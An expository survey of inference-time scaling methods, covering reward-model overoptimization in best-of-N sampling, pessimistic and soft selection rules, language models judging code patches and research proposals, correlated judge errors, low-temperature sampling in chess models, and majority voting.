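If the noise varies as much as the quality does, an answer's expected quality is half its score. The highest-scoring of 100 answers is then, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, compared with 2.51 without noise. A higher score still means higher expected quality, so more draws always help.

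Quality falls only if the scores become misleading near the top. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that may learn to reward length if longer answers are better throughout its training data. Strong selection then picks answers longer than any in that data, where the extra length no longer helps. They think such errors mostly account for β and ordinary noise mainly lowers α, but they did not test the two causes separately.

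### How much the comparisons are worth

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They consider a reward model trained on M comparisons and prove, for a simplified setting, that no selection method can gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence from the base model, and p is the probability that any given response is a possible answer to the current prompt. When K is the smaller term, the limit is the one already given for normally distributed scores. The other term comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are possible answers to the prompt. In this setting the comparisons give no information about any other response,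 so no method can do better than picking the best of those 2pM. Since K is about (log N) − 1, the limit stops rising when N reaches a few times 2pM.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded each proxy's peak gain over up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Plain log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than √(log M) when the researchers made the comparison labels noisy. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies.

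In either case, the returns to data diminish quickly. If the gain is exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the gain by only about 40%.

The good fit supports the formula more than it supports the theory behind it. In the theory, comparisons give no information about responses that were not compared. But the researchers tested their proxies on new prompts, where none of the responses had been compared, so any gain had to come from generalization. The theory represents generalization only through p, which the experiment did not measure.

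This formula levels off, while the one from Gao and colleagues turns down. The two are compatible because this formula gives an upper limit on what the best possible use of the comparisons could achieve, and theirs describes what happens when best-of-N continues past its peak.

### When wrong answers have the wider spread

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses a simple calculation to show how accuracy can rise and then fall on problems with right and wrong answers. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few draws, which one wins depends mostly on the average score of each group. With many draws, both top scores lie far above the averages, and the group whose scores are more spread out has the advantage, so accuracy can fall if that group is the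 wrong answers.

Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers follow one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The top score among n candidates from a bell curve is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. Ignoring the difference between the numbers of right and wrong candidates, the two top scores are equal when

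μ_c + σ_c √(2 log N) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 log N).

Solving for N gives the turnover point:

N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If right answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviation of wrong answers is 0.3 larger, N* is about 260. N* is very sensitive to the difference in standard deviation, falling to about 23 if the difference is 0.4 and rising to about 270,000 if it is 0.2.

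The table gives an example with the 0.3 gap. Right answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3, and 30% of candidates are right.

| Draws (N) | Expected top score among right answers | Expected top score among wrong answers | Chance that best-of-N returns a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.85 | 1.76 | 51% |
| 100 | 3.04 | 3.09 | 48% |
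| 1,000 | 3.88 | 4.08 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 4.54 | 4.89 | 24% |

With 10,000 draws, best-of-N is less accurate than a single candidate, which is right 30% of the time, even though the 10,000 candidates almost certainly include thousands of right answers. Accuracy peaks at about 20 draws, far fewer than the formula's N* of 260. Yano and colleagues report that the formula matched the best number of draws well in their own simulations, but they describe N* as a rough crossover point, not the exact optimum.

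The example also shows that a candidate with a very high score can be less likely to be right than one with a lower score. The chance of being right peaks at 53%, at a score of about 2.4. At a score of 5 it is only 23%, because scores that extreme come mostly from the group with the wider spread of scores.

Other combinations of mean and spread produce other patterns. If right answers have both the higher mean and the wider spread, accuracy climbs toward 100%, but the error rate shrinks only as a power of N, not exponentially as with a perfect verifier. If wrong answers have both, accuracy falls from the start. If right answers have the lower mean but the wider spread, accuracy falls at first and later recovers.

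### What real reward models do

Yano and colleagues scored the samples released by Brown and colleagues with six recent reward models to find out which pattern is common. The samples included 10,000 answers from each language model to each problem, for 2,878 pairs of model and problem. They report score statistics for three sets of answers, two from MATH and one from GSM8K. Right answers had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations of reward model and answer set, and wrong answers had the wider spread in 16. The spread may be wider because wrong answers are more varied, since some are nonsense and others are right except for one step.

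About 71% of individual cases met both conditions for a later decline. Yet with most of the reward models, average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 draws. With one 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the average rose from 33.5% at 32 draws to 39.5% at 8,192, but accuracy on the problems where overoptimization occurred fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

One reason for the difference is that the turnover can come very late. Putting the reported statistics for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MATH answers into the formula gives an N* of about 4 for one reward model, about 70 for another, and roughly 25,000 for the Skywork model. These figures are crude because they pool different problems and the real scores don't closely follow bell curves. Most of the score distributions lean toward low values, so very high scores are rarer than the formula assumes.

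Yano and colleagues also propose a way to stop early without knowing which answers are right. After at least 32 draws, their method fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and assumes the one with the higher mean represents the right answers. It stops drawing if the other curve is wider and the number of draws has passed the estimated N*. With the Skywork model and a limit of 8,192 draws, this cut the number of draws by 28% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. On the problems with overoptimization, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, but always stopping at 32 draws gave 15.7%.

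The method fails if the curve with the higher mean represents the wrong answers. It may then stop just before accuracy would have recovered, but only about 1.4% of cases met the conditions for this.

### A limit for every selection method

A cleverer rule than best-of-N might avoid the decline, but it would still depend on the same faulty scores. Huang and colleagues express the minimum shortfall mentioned earlier in terms of two quantities. One is ε, the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's outputs. The other, C, compares the base model with a better distribution that we would like to sample from. It is the average number of times likelier that distribution's outputs are than under the base model. For every selection method, there are cases in which the average true reward falls short of the better distribution's by at least

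¼ √C ε.

To see where √C ε comes from, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and only 1% of the base model's outputs are good. A distribution that returns only those outputs makes each one 100 times as likely, so C = 100. Suppose also that the reward model is exactly right about the bad outputs and wrong by 0.2 about the good ones. Its root-mean-square error ε is √(0.01 × 0.2²) = 0.02, but √C ε is 0.2, the full error on the good outputs. The average error over typical outputs can be small even when the error is large on the rare outputs that selection is meant to find.

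Best-of-N can also make the reward model's worst mistakes up to N times as common, because it can make any output up to N times as likely. An error of ε on ordinary outputs can grow to √N ε among the selected outputs. If ε is 0.02, the error can reach 0.2 with 100 draws and 1, the entire range of the reward, with 2,500.

Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the shortfall of best-of-N that has two parts. One is roughly proportional to C/N and shrinks because more draws make a good candidate likelier, while the other, √N ε, grows with N. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is lowest at N = (C/ε)^(2/3), where it equals (C ε²)^(1/3). When C ε² is 0.001, this is 0.1, about three times the 0.03 from √C ε. They also construct cases in which the shortfall grows like √N ε and show that no single choice of N fixes the problem in general.

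Best-of-N does much better when the better distribution makes each output at most a fixed number of times more likely, as in the example with 1% good outputs. With a well-chosen N, it then comes within a logarithmic factor of the general limit. Tasks with only right and wrong answers often meet this condition.

### Pessimistic selection

In best-of-N, a larger N makes it more likely that the samples include a good answer, but it also makes the final choice depend more on the reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that separates these two effects by adding a second setting, β (unrelated to the β of Gao and colleagues).

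The method first draws N candidates and sets a cutoff score that they exceed by β on average, counting those below it as zero. It then draws new candidates one at a time. It rejects any that score below the cutoff and accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to how far it exceeds the cutoff. It returns the first candidate it accepts.

For example, suppose the first four candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and β is 0.1. The cutoff is 0.55, because the top two scores exceed it by 0.05 and 0.35, an average of 0.1 across all four candidates. A new candidate that scores 0.9 is seven times as likely to be accepted as one that scores 0.6. If the maximum score is 1, no output can be more than 4.5 times as likely with this cutoff as under the base model. Drawing more candidates makes the cutoff more accurate but doesn't make the selection more extreme.

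The rule is called pessimistic because it limits how much the method relies on high scores that might be mistakes. With β close to ε/√C, its shortfall is at most a constant multiple of √C ε, and this guarantee still holds as N grows. In practice, ε and C are unknown, so users have to find a good β by experiment. On GSM8K, with the OASST reward model, Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew for several base models, while the pessimistic rule kept its gains.

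A simpler way to soften selection is to pick randomly among the N candidates, favoring those with higher scores. Aminian and colleagues analyze a version that picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(b × score). Setting b to zero ignores the scores, and a very large b gives ordinary best-of-N. They found that intermediate values reduced overoptimization, especially when the reward model was poor.

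### Judging best-of-N by comparisons

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, a reply from March 2026, questions how Huang and colleagues measure error and performance. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which candidate best-of-N returns, but it can make the squared error much larger. Developers also usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers, so a true numerical reward may not exist. The paper instead measures a reward model's error by how often it ranks two typical outputs in the wrong order, and a selection method's performance by its win rate against the base model.

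Best-of-N is nearly optimal in this sense, but only with a well-chosen N. The pessimistic rule can do much worse by these measures because it was designed to protect the average reward, not the win rate.

Too many draws can still cause overoptimization, even when the reward model ranks nearly every pair correctly. Suppose 0.5% of outputs are terrible but get the highest scores, and the reward model ranks all the others perfectly, so that it ranks 99% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-N returns a terrible output whenever the candidates include one, which happens 5% of the time with ten draws, 39% with a hundred and 99% with a thousand. The paper therefore proposes a modified best-of-N that penalizes making any output much more likely than it is under the base model. This version is also optimal for the win rate, and its guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

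The two papers don't contradict each other, because win rate doesn't measure the size of each win or loss, so a method can have a high win rate and a low average reward. Win rate works well for choosing between two drafts of an essay, where small differences in score mean little. Average reward is the better measure when a few very bad answers could cause most of the harm.

According to the 2026 paper, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly beat the pessimistic rule in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, giving either better answers or equally good ones with fewer draws. But choosing N well requires a set of problems with trustworthy labels, and the best N for one reward model or type of problem may be far too large for another.

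## Language models as judges of software fixes and research

Training a reward model takes thousands of labeled answers or comparisons. A general-purpose language model can judge answers from written instructions alone, including answers it wrote itself. This would help a developer who has a new bug and no tests for the fix.

In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure for judging patches (proposed code changes) on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, independently wrote eight patches for each issue. At least one of the eight passed the benchmark's hidden tests on 79.0% of issues. The judging procedure, which had no access to those tests, picked a passing patch on 76.4% of issues. A separate run with one attempt per issue solved 67.0%.

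### How the judging works

The procedure starts by calling a model five separate times for each patch. Each call, known as a critic, reads the issue and the patch and decides whether the patch fixes the issue without breaking anything else. The procedure discards a patch if all five critics reject it.

A model then compares every pair of remaining patches. The prompt instructs it to state in one sentence what is probably wrong with the code, list what each patch changes, and check whether those changes would fix the problem or have side effects before it names a winner or declares a tie. The prompt also instructs it not to pick a patch for being longer or more thorough. Language models can select an option merely because of its position, so the model compares each pair in both orders, and a patch wins only if the model picks it both times. Each win earns a point, and the patch with the most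 points becomes the answer.

| How the patch is chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| At random from the eight | 68.4% |
| The shortest patch | 69.4% |
| The patch most similar to the others | 70.0% |
| Comparisons, one vote per pair | 75.5% |
| Comparisons, three votes per pair | 76.2% |
| Comparisons, fifteen votes per pair | 75.9% |
| Critics, then comparisons | 76.4% |
| A perfect verifier | 79.0% |

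The comparisons accounted for most of the improvement. Eight attempts cost about $0.90 per issue, and one vote per pair added $0.07.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues measure a selection method by the share of the possible gain that it recovers. Compared with the separate run, a perfect verifier would have gained 12 points, and their procedure gained 9.4, or 78% of that. The average of the eight attempts, 68.4%, is a fairer baseline because it comes from the same patches, and against it the procedure recovers 75% of the possible gain. Of the 118 issues that remained unsolved, 105 had no correct patch among the eight, so better selection could have solved only 13 more. More attempts wouldn't have helped much either, since sixteen per issue raised coverage only to 79.2%.

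### Turning a slight preference into a reliable one

A judge doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. Suppose that whenever it compares a right patch with a wrong one, it prefers the right one with probability 1/2 + σ, where σ may be small. If the votes are independent, the chance that the majority of r votes picks the wrong patch is at most

e^(−2rσ²).

If each vote is right 55% of the time, the majority of 101 votes is right 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 votes is right 99.9% of the time. The number of votes needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/σ², where σ is the judge's advantage over chance (0.05 here), so a judge with half the advantage needs four times as many votes.

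To pick a right patch from a whole group, it is enough that every right patch beats every wrong one. If there are U wrong patches, each right patch then has at least U wins. A wrong patch has at most U − 1, all against other wrong patches. The top scorer is therefore right, however erratic the comparisons between two right patches or two wrong ones. Sunkaraneni and colleagues add up the chances of failure over all pairs. If k patches include a right one, the chance of choosing a wrong one is at most

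k² (1 − β)^m e^(−2rσ²),

where m is the number of critics per patch and β is the chance that a critic rejects a wrong patch. With eight patches, no critics and σ = 0.1, about 360 votes per pair push this limit below 5%. The formula assumes that critics never reject a right patch. If each does so with probability γ, the limit rises by mγ, so adding critics can eventually do harm.

The theorem requires little accuracy from the judge, but it makes two strong assumptions, that the votes are independent and that the judge is more likely to pick the right patch than the wrong one in every pair, not just on average. The experiment suggests that the second assumption fails on some issues. Going from three votes per pair to fifteen didn't raise the success rate, which stayed about three points below coverage.

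### When judges share their mistakes

A judge's average accuracy doesn't show whether taking a majority vote over repeated comparisons will help. Suppose a judge prefers the right patch in 60% of comparisons. If it has a 60% chance of being right on every pair, enough votes bring its accuracy close to 100%. If it is always right on 60% of pairs and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy stays at 60% even after a thousand votes.

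Asking several models doesn't solve the problem if they all make the same mistakes. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. On average, a judge accepted a wrong answer 51% of the time. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, only about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more.

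Iyengar also worked out exactly when majority judging backfires. Let T_k be the probability that a majority of k calls accepts a right answer, and F_k the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Majority judging lowers the precision ceiling, compared with a single call, if

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

In words, it does harm if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones.

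For example, suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and 60% of its wrong answers are convincing. Each call to the judge accepts convincing wrong answers 75% of the time and other wrong answers 5% of the time. A single call then accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over a very large number of calls accepts 60%, because it accepts all the convincing ones. If every call accepts the same 90% of right answers, the vote accepts that same 90%, and the ceiling (the share of accepted answers that are right) falls from 56% to 50%. But if each call has a 60% chance of accepting any given right answer, the vote accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

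On MATH-500, using nine calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. Because the factor was larger for wrong answers, the condition for harm held for the benchmark as a whole, but the success rate changed by no more than 0.3 points. On the science questions of GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the success rate with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points. Iyengar predicted this gain to within 0.2 points from a labeled sample of other GPQA questions, so one can estimate in advance whether extra judging is worthwhile.

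A judge can also apply the wrong criterion. On CommonGen, which requires a text that includes certain concepts, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that their procedure lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%. The judge presumably chose well-written texts over complete ones, in which case more votes would make that choice more certain.

### What a judge needs to know

Drawing more candidates does not necessarily make it easier to tell which are right. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a constructed example in which a hundred patches are possible, 99 of them fine and one harmful, and the model proposes all hundred equally often, whichever one is harmful. Even a million samples don't help the judge identify the harmful one. To beat chance in every case, the judge would have to pick patch 2 over patch 1 more than half the time if patch 1 is harmful, and patch 1 over patch 2 more than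 half the time if patch 2 is. But it has the same evidence in both cases, so its probability of picking each patch is also the same, and the two probabilities can't both exceed one half.

The missing information has to come from somewhere else, such as running the code or knowing how similar programs work. To measure how much information matters, Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a set of patches fixed and changed only what the judge could see. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B had written eight patches per issue, and at least one was right for 79.2% of issues. When the judge saw only the issue and the patches, it preferred the right patch in 54% of comparisons between a right and a wrong one, counting a tie as half. With access to the rest of the code repository, it did so in 59%. This access raised the share of issues solved from 67.0% to 69.6%, and the share of the possible gain recovered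 from 24% to 40%.

Those recovery rates imply a baseline of about 63%, although the paper also reports an average of 66.4% for this model's patches. With 66.4% as the baseline, the rates would be about 5% and 25%. The repository helped with either baseline, but it made each judgment much slower, and the gain of 13 issues out of 500 was modest.

### When judging is easier than generating

A model can improve on its own answers by judging them only if it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the paper's example, the model is asked how much a babysitter earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour. Three of its five answers correctly give $10, so the accuracy is 60%. The judge accepts two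 of those three and one wrong answer, which adds an invented $2 bonus. The accepted answers are therefore 66.7% accurate, and the gap is 6.7 points.

Song and colleagues measured the gap for open models from 2023 and 2024, drawing 128 answers per question and judging each answer once. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, even though the largest, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% of the questions correctly. Checking who wrote a book takes the same knowledge as naming the author, so a model that doesn't know the author can't check its answer either.

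Checking a completed sudoku grid is much easier than completing one. Yet on small 4-by-4 puzzles, judging raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model from 9% to 26% but did nothing for the smaller models. Song and colleagues suggest, as an after-the-fact explanation, that most models' training had included examples of checking mathematics but not sudoku. The result shows that a task can be easy to check in principle but too hard for a particular model to check.

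The gap also depends on which model wrote the answers. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 25 points when the largest Qwen-2 model judged the smallest model's answers, but by only 2 points when it judged its own. Accuracy fell by 4 points when the smallest model judged the largest model's answers. A strong model's answers leave less room for improvement, and the remaining errors are harder to catch, as with program tests.

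Judges also tend to be generous when they score one answer at a time. The models that Song and colleagues tested gave 10 more often than any other score on a scale from 1 to 10. Such scores can't distinguish between good answers. With eight candidates per problem on GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found a tie for the top critic score on 93% of problems. Selecting by critic score gave the right answer 62.8% of the time, while comparing candidates with each other gave it 75.5% of the time.

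Using different kinds of checks can also improve judging, because they can catch errors that repeating one check may miss. Song and colleagues asked the same model to judge answers in different ways, for example with and without written reasoning, and found that the verdicts were only weakly correlated. Keeping only the answers that passed every useful check improved the results.

### Why more candidates can make judging more accurate

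Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested how well a model can do by judging its own answers with a lot of computation. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) wrote 200 answers to each problem and checked the promising ones 50 times each. In each check, it rewrote the answer as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. In a small test on AIME problems, skipping the rewriting raised both error rates, for rejecting right answers and for accepting wrong ones, from 7% to 11% or 12%. If the top candidates had nearly equal scores but different final answers, the model compared them in pairs, focusing on where they diverged.

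| Problem set | One attempt | Majority vote among 200 | Self-verification of 200 | Perfect verifier with 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench reasoning puzzles (140 problems) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

These numbers come from single runs, and the AIME set is very small. Still, on one AIME problem, the only correct answer among 200 got the judge's highest score, even though 124 answers gave the same wrong number. The correct answer passed 98% of its checks, and the best-scoring wrong answer passed 76%.

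More candidates also made the judging more accurate. To separate this from the rise in coverage, Zhao and colleagues looked only at problems with at least one right answer among the candidates. Accuracy on these problems rose with the number of candidates, whereas with a reward model it can fall. They explain that right answers differ in quality, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one with complete and careful reasoning, which is easier to verify.

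This is consistent with the proof about the hundred patches, because the samples in that proof were constructed to contain no clues. Here the judge could read the reasoning behind each answer, and comparing answers showed it where to look for errors. On MATH, self-verification without the pairwise comparisons solved 457 problems, fewer than majority voting. The experiment stopped at 200 candidates, however, and accuracy could still fall with more, as it does with some reward models only after many more than 200 draws.

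With all this checking, the full procedure would have cost about $650 per problem at the prices of the time. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks cut this to about $200, and using a cheaper model as the judge cut it to $12.

The accuracy also depended on careful instructions. Zhao and colleagues collected hard cases from their experiments and gave them to other models with only a short description of the task. GPT-4o recognized 31% of the wrong answers as wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, it picked the right one 43% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, picked the right one 84.5% of the time.

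### Research proposals, which have no answer key

In the mathematics and software experiments, answer keys or hidden tests showed whether the judge was right. Proposals for AI safety research have neither, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared language models' choices with those of experienced researchers.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. That researcher's preference serves as the right answer.

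To estimate how well people do at this task, Baig and colleagues used scores from other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first one. These scores favored the same proposal 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. But the benchmark contains only clear cases. Before the discussions and without filtering, researchers agreed on 53% of choices between proposals for the same question, so for many such choices there may be no expert consensus for a model to match.

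The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice 60% of the time. The others scored as low as 41%, and none differed clearly from chance. With so few pairs, the best of 19 models choosing independently at random would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 probably did have some real ability, however. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it matched the researcher's choice in 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions.

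Those figures imply that it matched only about a quarter of the 18 pairs where both proposals addressed the same question. On these pairs, models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question better, although the instructions said not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. A judge that is right 60% of the time would be good enough for amplification if it had that chance on every pair, but extra votes can't correct a bias that all the votes share.

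The task may also have been harder for models because Baig and colleagues had used Opus 4.6 to put the proposals through several rounds of best-of-N selection, which probably removed most of the flaws that a model could easily spot. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the commenter thought that Fable 5 had used few tokens and no web search.

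Baig and colleagues describe Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as being at the frontier on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance. So general ability doesn't guarantee that a model will agree with these researchers.

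## Chess games and majority votes, where there is no verifier

A perfect imitator never beats the best expert in its training data if we sample from it without modification. Zhang and colleagues proved this and also showed that lowering the temperature can be enough to beat every expert. This method needs no verifier and only one candidate.

### What temperature does

Temperature is a setting that users can change whenever they sample from a model. At temperature τ, a token with probability p_i gets the new probability

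p_i^(1/τ) / Σ p_j^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower temperatures move probability toward the likeliest token. If three chess moves have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, a temperature of 0.5 turns these into 46%, 36% and 18%. At 0.1, the first move has 79% and the third less than 1%. Near zero, the model plays the first move practically every time. Always taking the likeliest token is called greedy decoding.

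### Chess models that beat their teachers

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained small models called ChessFormer on written game records from a collection of about a billion games on Lichess, a free chess website. Each model trained only on games by players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. On this kind of scale, a player rated 500 points higher than an opponent should score about 95% against them. The models learned to predict the next character of the game record, without being given the rules, the board position or the players' ratings.

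Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three of its levels. The models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was 0.001, well above anyone whose games they had learned from, but they did not beat their limits at a temperature of 1. The model limited to 1500 did not exceed its limit at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move the 1000 model might make. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by 2.2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of the model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice also rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. A weak player can play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, so avoiding a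 few blunders makes a large difference.

Lichess had noticed something similar with Maia, a family of neural networks trained to predict the moves of players at particular levels. Each Maia plays better than the players it was trained on, according to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, which compares playing Maia 1100 to facing a committee of 1100-rated players. The instructions on the project's code page, *maia chess*, are to turn off the search that chess programs normally use to look ahead, so search can't explain the stronger play.

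### Why the errors cancel

Suppose two players contribute equally to the training data. In a certain position, each plays the right move 40% of the time and a blunder the other 60%, but each makes a different blunder. In the combined data, the right move has a probability of 40% and each blunder has 30%. A model that copies the data plays the right move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and almost always at a temperature near zero, even though each player's most frequent move was a blunder. If both players make the same blunder, it has a probability of 60% in the data, and the model almost always plays it at a temperature near zero.

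Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert exactly when always choosing the most likely answer does. This happens in two cases they give: a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random, and a group of specialists who are each always right in one field and guess at random elsewhere. With ten specialists and 20 possible answers, the right answer has a probability of 14.5% and each wrong one 4.5%, so the most likely answer is right even though nine of the ten specialists are guessing.

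The proofs assume that the model has unlimited data and copies it perfectly, that all experts contribute equally on every question, and that every test question could have appeared in training. Chess breaks the last assumption, because most positions after about move 15 occur only once in the data. For these positions, the model has no recorded votes to count and must generalize from similar ones.

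The players' errors also have to differ, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of variety. They measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety at each higher rating limit. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. In a separate toy experiment, they controlled how much five artificial experts differed. The model beat the best expert only when the experts differed a lot and the temperature was low.

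The chess evidence for this explanation is weaker. With only three limits, variety and playing strength changed together, and a small model that isn't given the board position may be unable to play much above 1500. The Maia networks do take the board as input, and if Lichess is right that even Maia 1900 plays above its level, too little variety among stronger players can't be the whole explanation.

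### Three ways to outperform the experts

Abreu and colleagues call this cancellation of errors denoising and distinguish it from two other routes, selection and generalization. In selection, experts write mostly about what they know, as with the lawyer and the cryptographer. In generalization, the model combines what several experts know, as with the question about the author's birthplace.

They tested all three with the same kind of invented facts. For denoising, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen wrong belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts, GPT-2 answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. About 20 experts agreed on each right answer, while the other 80 split among different wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed near the experts' 20%.

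To test selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of only 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it improved the more the experts kept to their own areas. Selection doesn't require experts to make different mistakes, so it works even if all the non-experts share a misconception, provided they seldom write about it.

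Generalization was harder. Abreu and colleagues tested it with a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. On questions that required facts from two experts, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which answers were common. Rewording the training texts in varied ways raised accuracy to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate fact first raised it to over 60%. They point out that writing out this fact turns generalization into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each half of the question.

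### Voting on final answers

A model's most likely chess move can be read almost directly from its probabilities. In a mathematics problem, however, thousands of different chains of reasoning can end in the same number. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all those chains, which no one can compute. A majority vote estimates it by sampling many candidates and counting their final answers. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that, with enough candidates, the vote returns the model's most probable answer.

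Whether that answer is right depends on how the model's wrong answers are distributed. The table compares two problems that the model gets right 30% of the time. On the first, it gives each of fourteen wrong answers 5% of the time. On the second, it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and six others 5% of the time each. Ties are broken at random.

| Votes | Right answer wins when every wrong answer has 5% | Right answer wins when one wrong answer has 40% |
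|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 68% | 34% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 11% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | under 0.01% |

With a perfect verifier, ten draws would solve either problem 97% of the time. According to *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025), best-of-N benefits from any probability on the right answer, while voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one.

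The number of votes needed depends on γ, the gap in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up. If there are m possible answers, the chance that N votes fail to return the most common one is at most

(m − 1) e^(−Nγ²/2),

according to a proof in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026). For the first problem in the table, γ is 0.25 and about 180 votes guarantee 95% reliability, although far fewer are enough in practice. A gap one-tenth as large needs a hundred times as many votes. Once the vote has settled on most problems, more samples change little, as happened on MATH.

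*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) estimated the accuracy of majority voting with unlimited samples. On the 2025 AIME, it was 90.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 73.0% for a 9-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. A weighted mixture of the two reached 93.3%, one more problem than the better model solved alone. A weaker model can help, as the second chess player did, if its most common wrong answers differ from the stronger model's.

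*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also supports mixing models, reporting that agreement between different models was a much better guide to the right answer than agreement within one model. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. The benefit of mixing may therefore shrink as models improve.

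### When a vote makes things worse

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared majority voting with a single sample on the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, using 64 samples per question. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. But it raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

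Voting can raise average accuracy because the gains are larger than the losses. If the right answer isn't the most common one, its probability is at most 50%, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 points. When the right answer is the most common, the gain can be more than 50 points. The largest loss Bahuguna found was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

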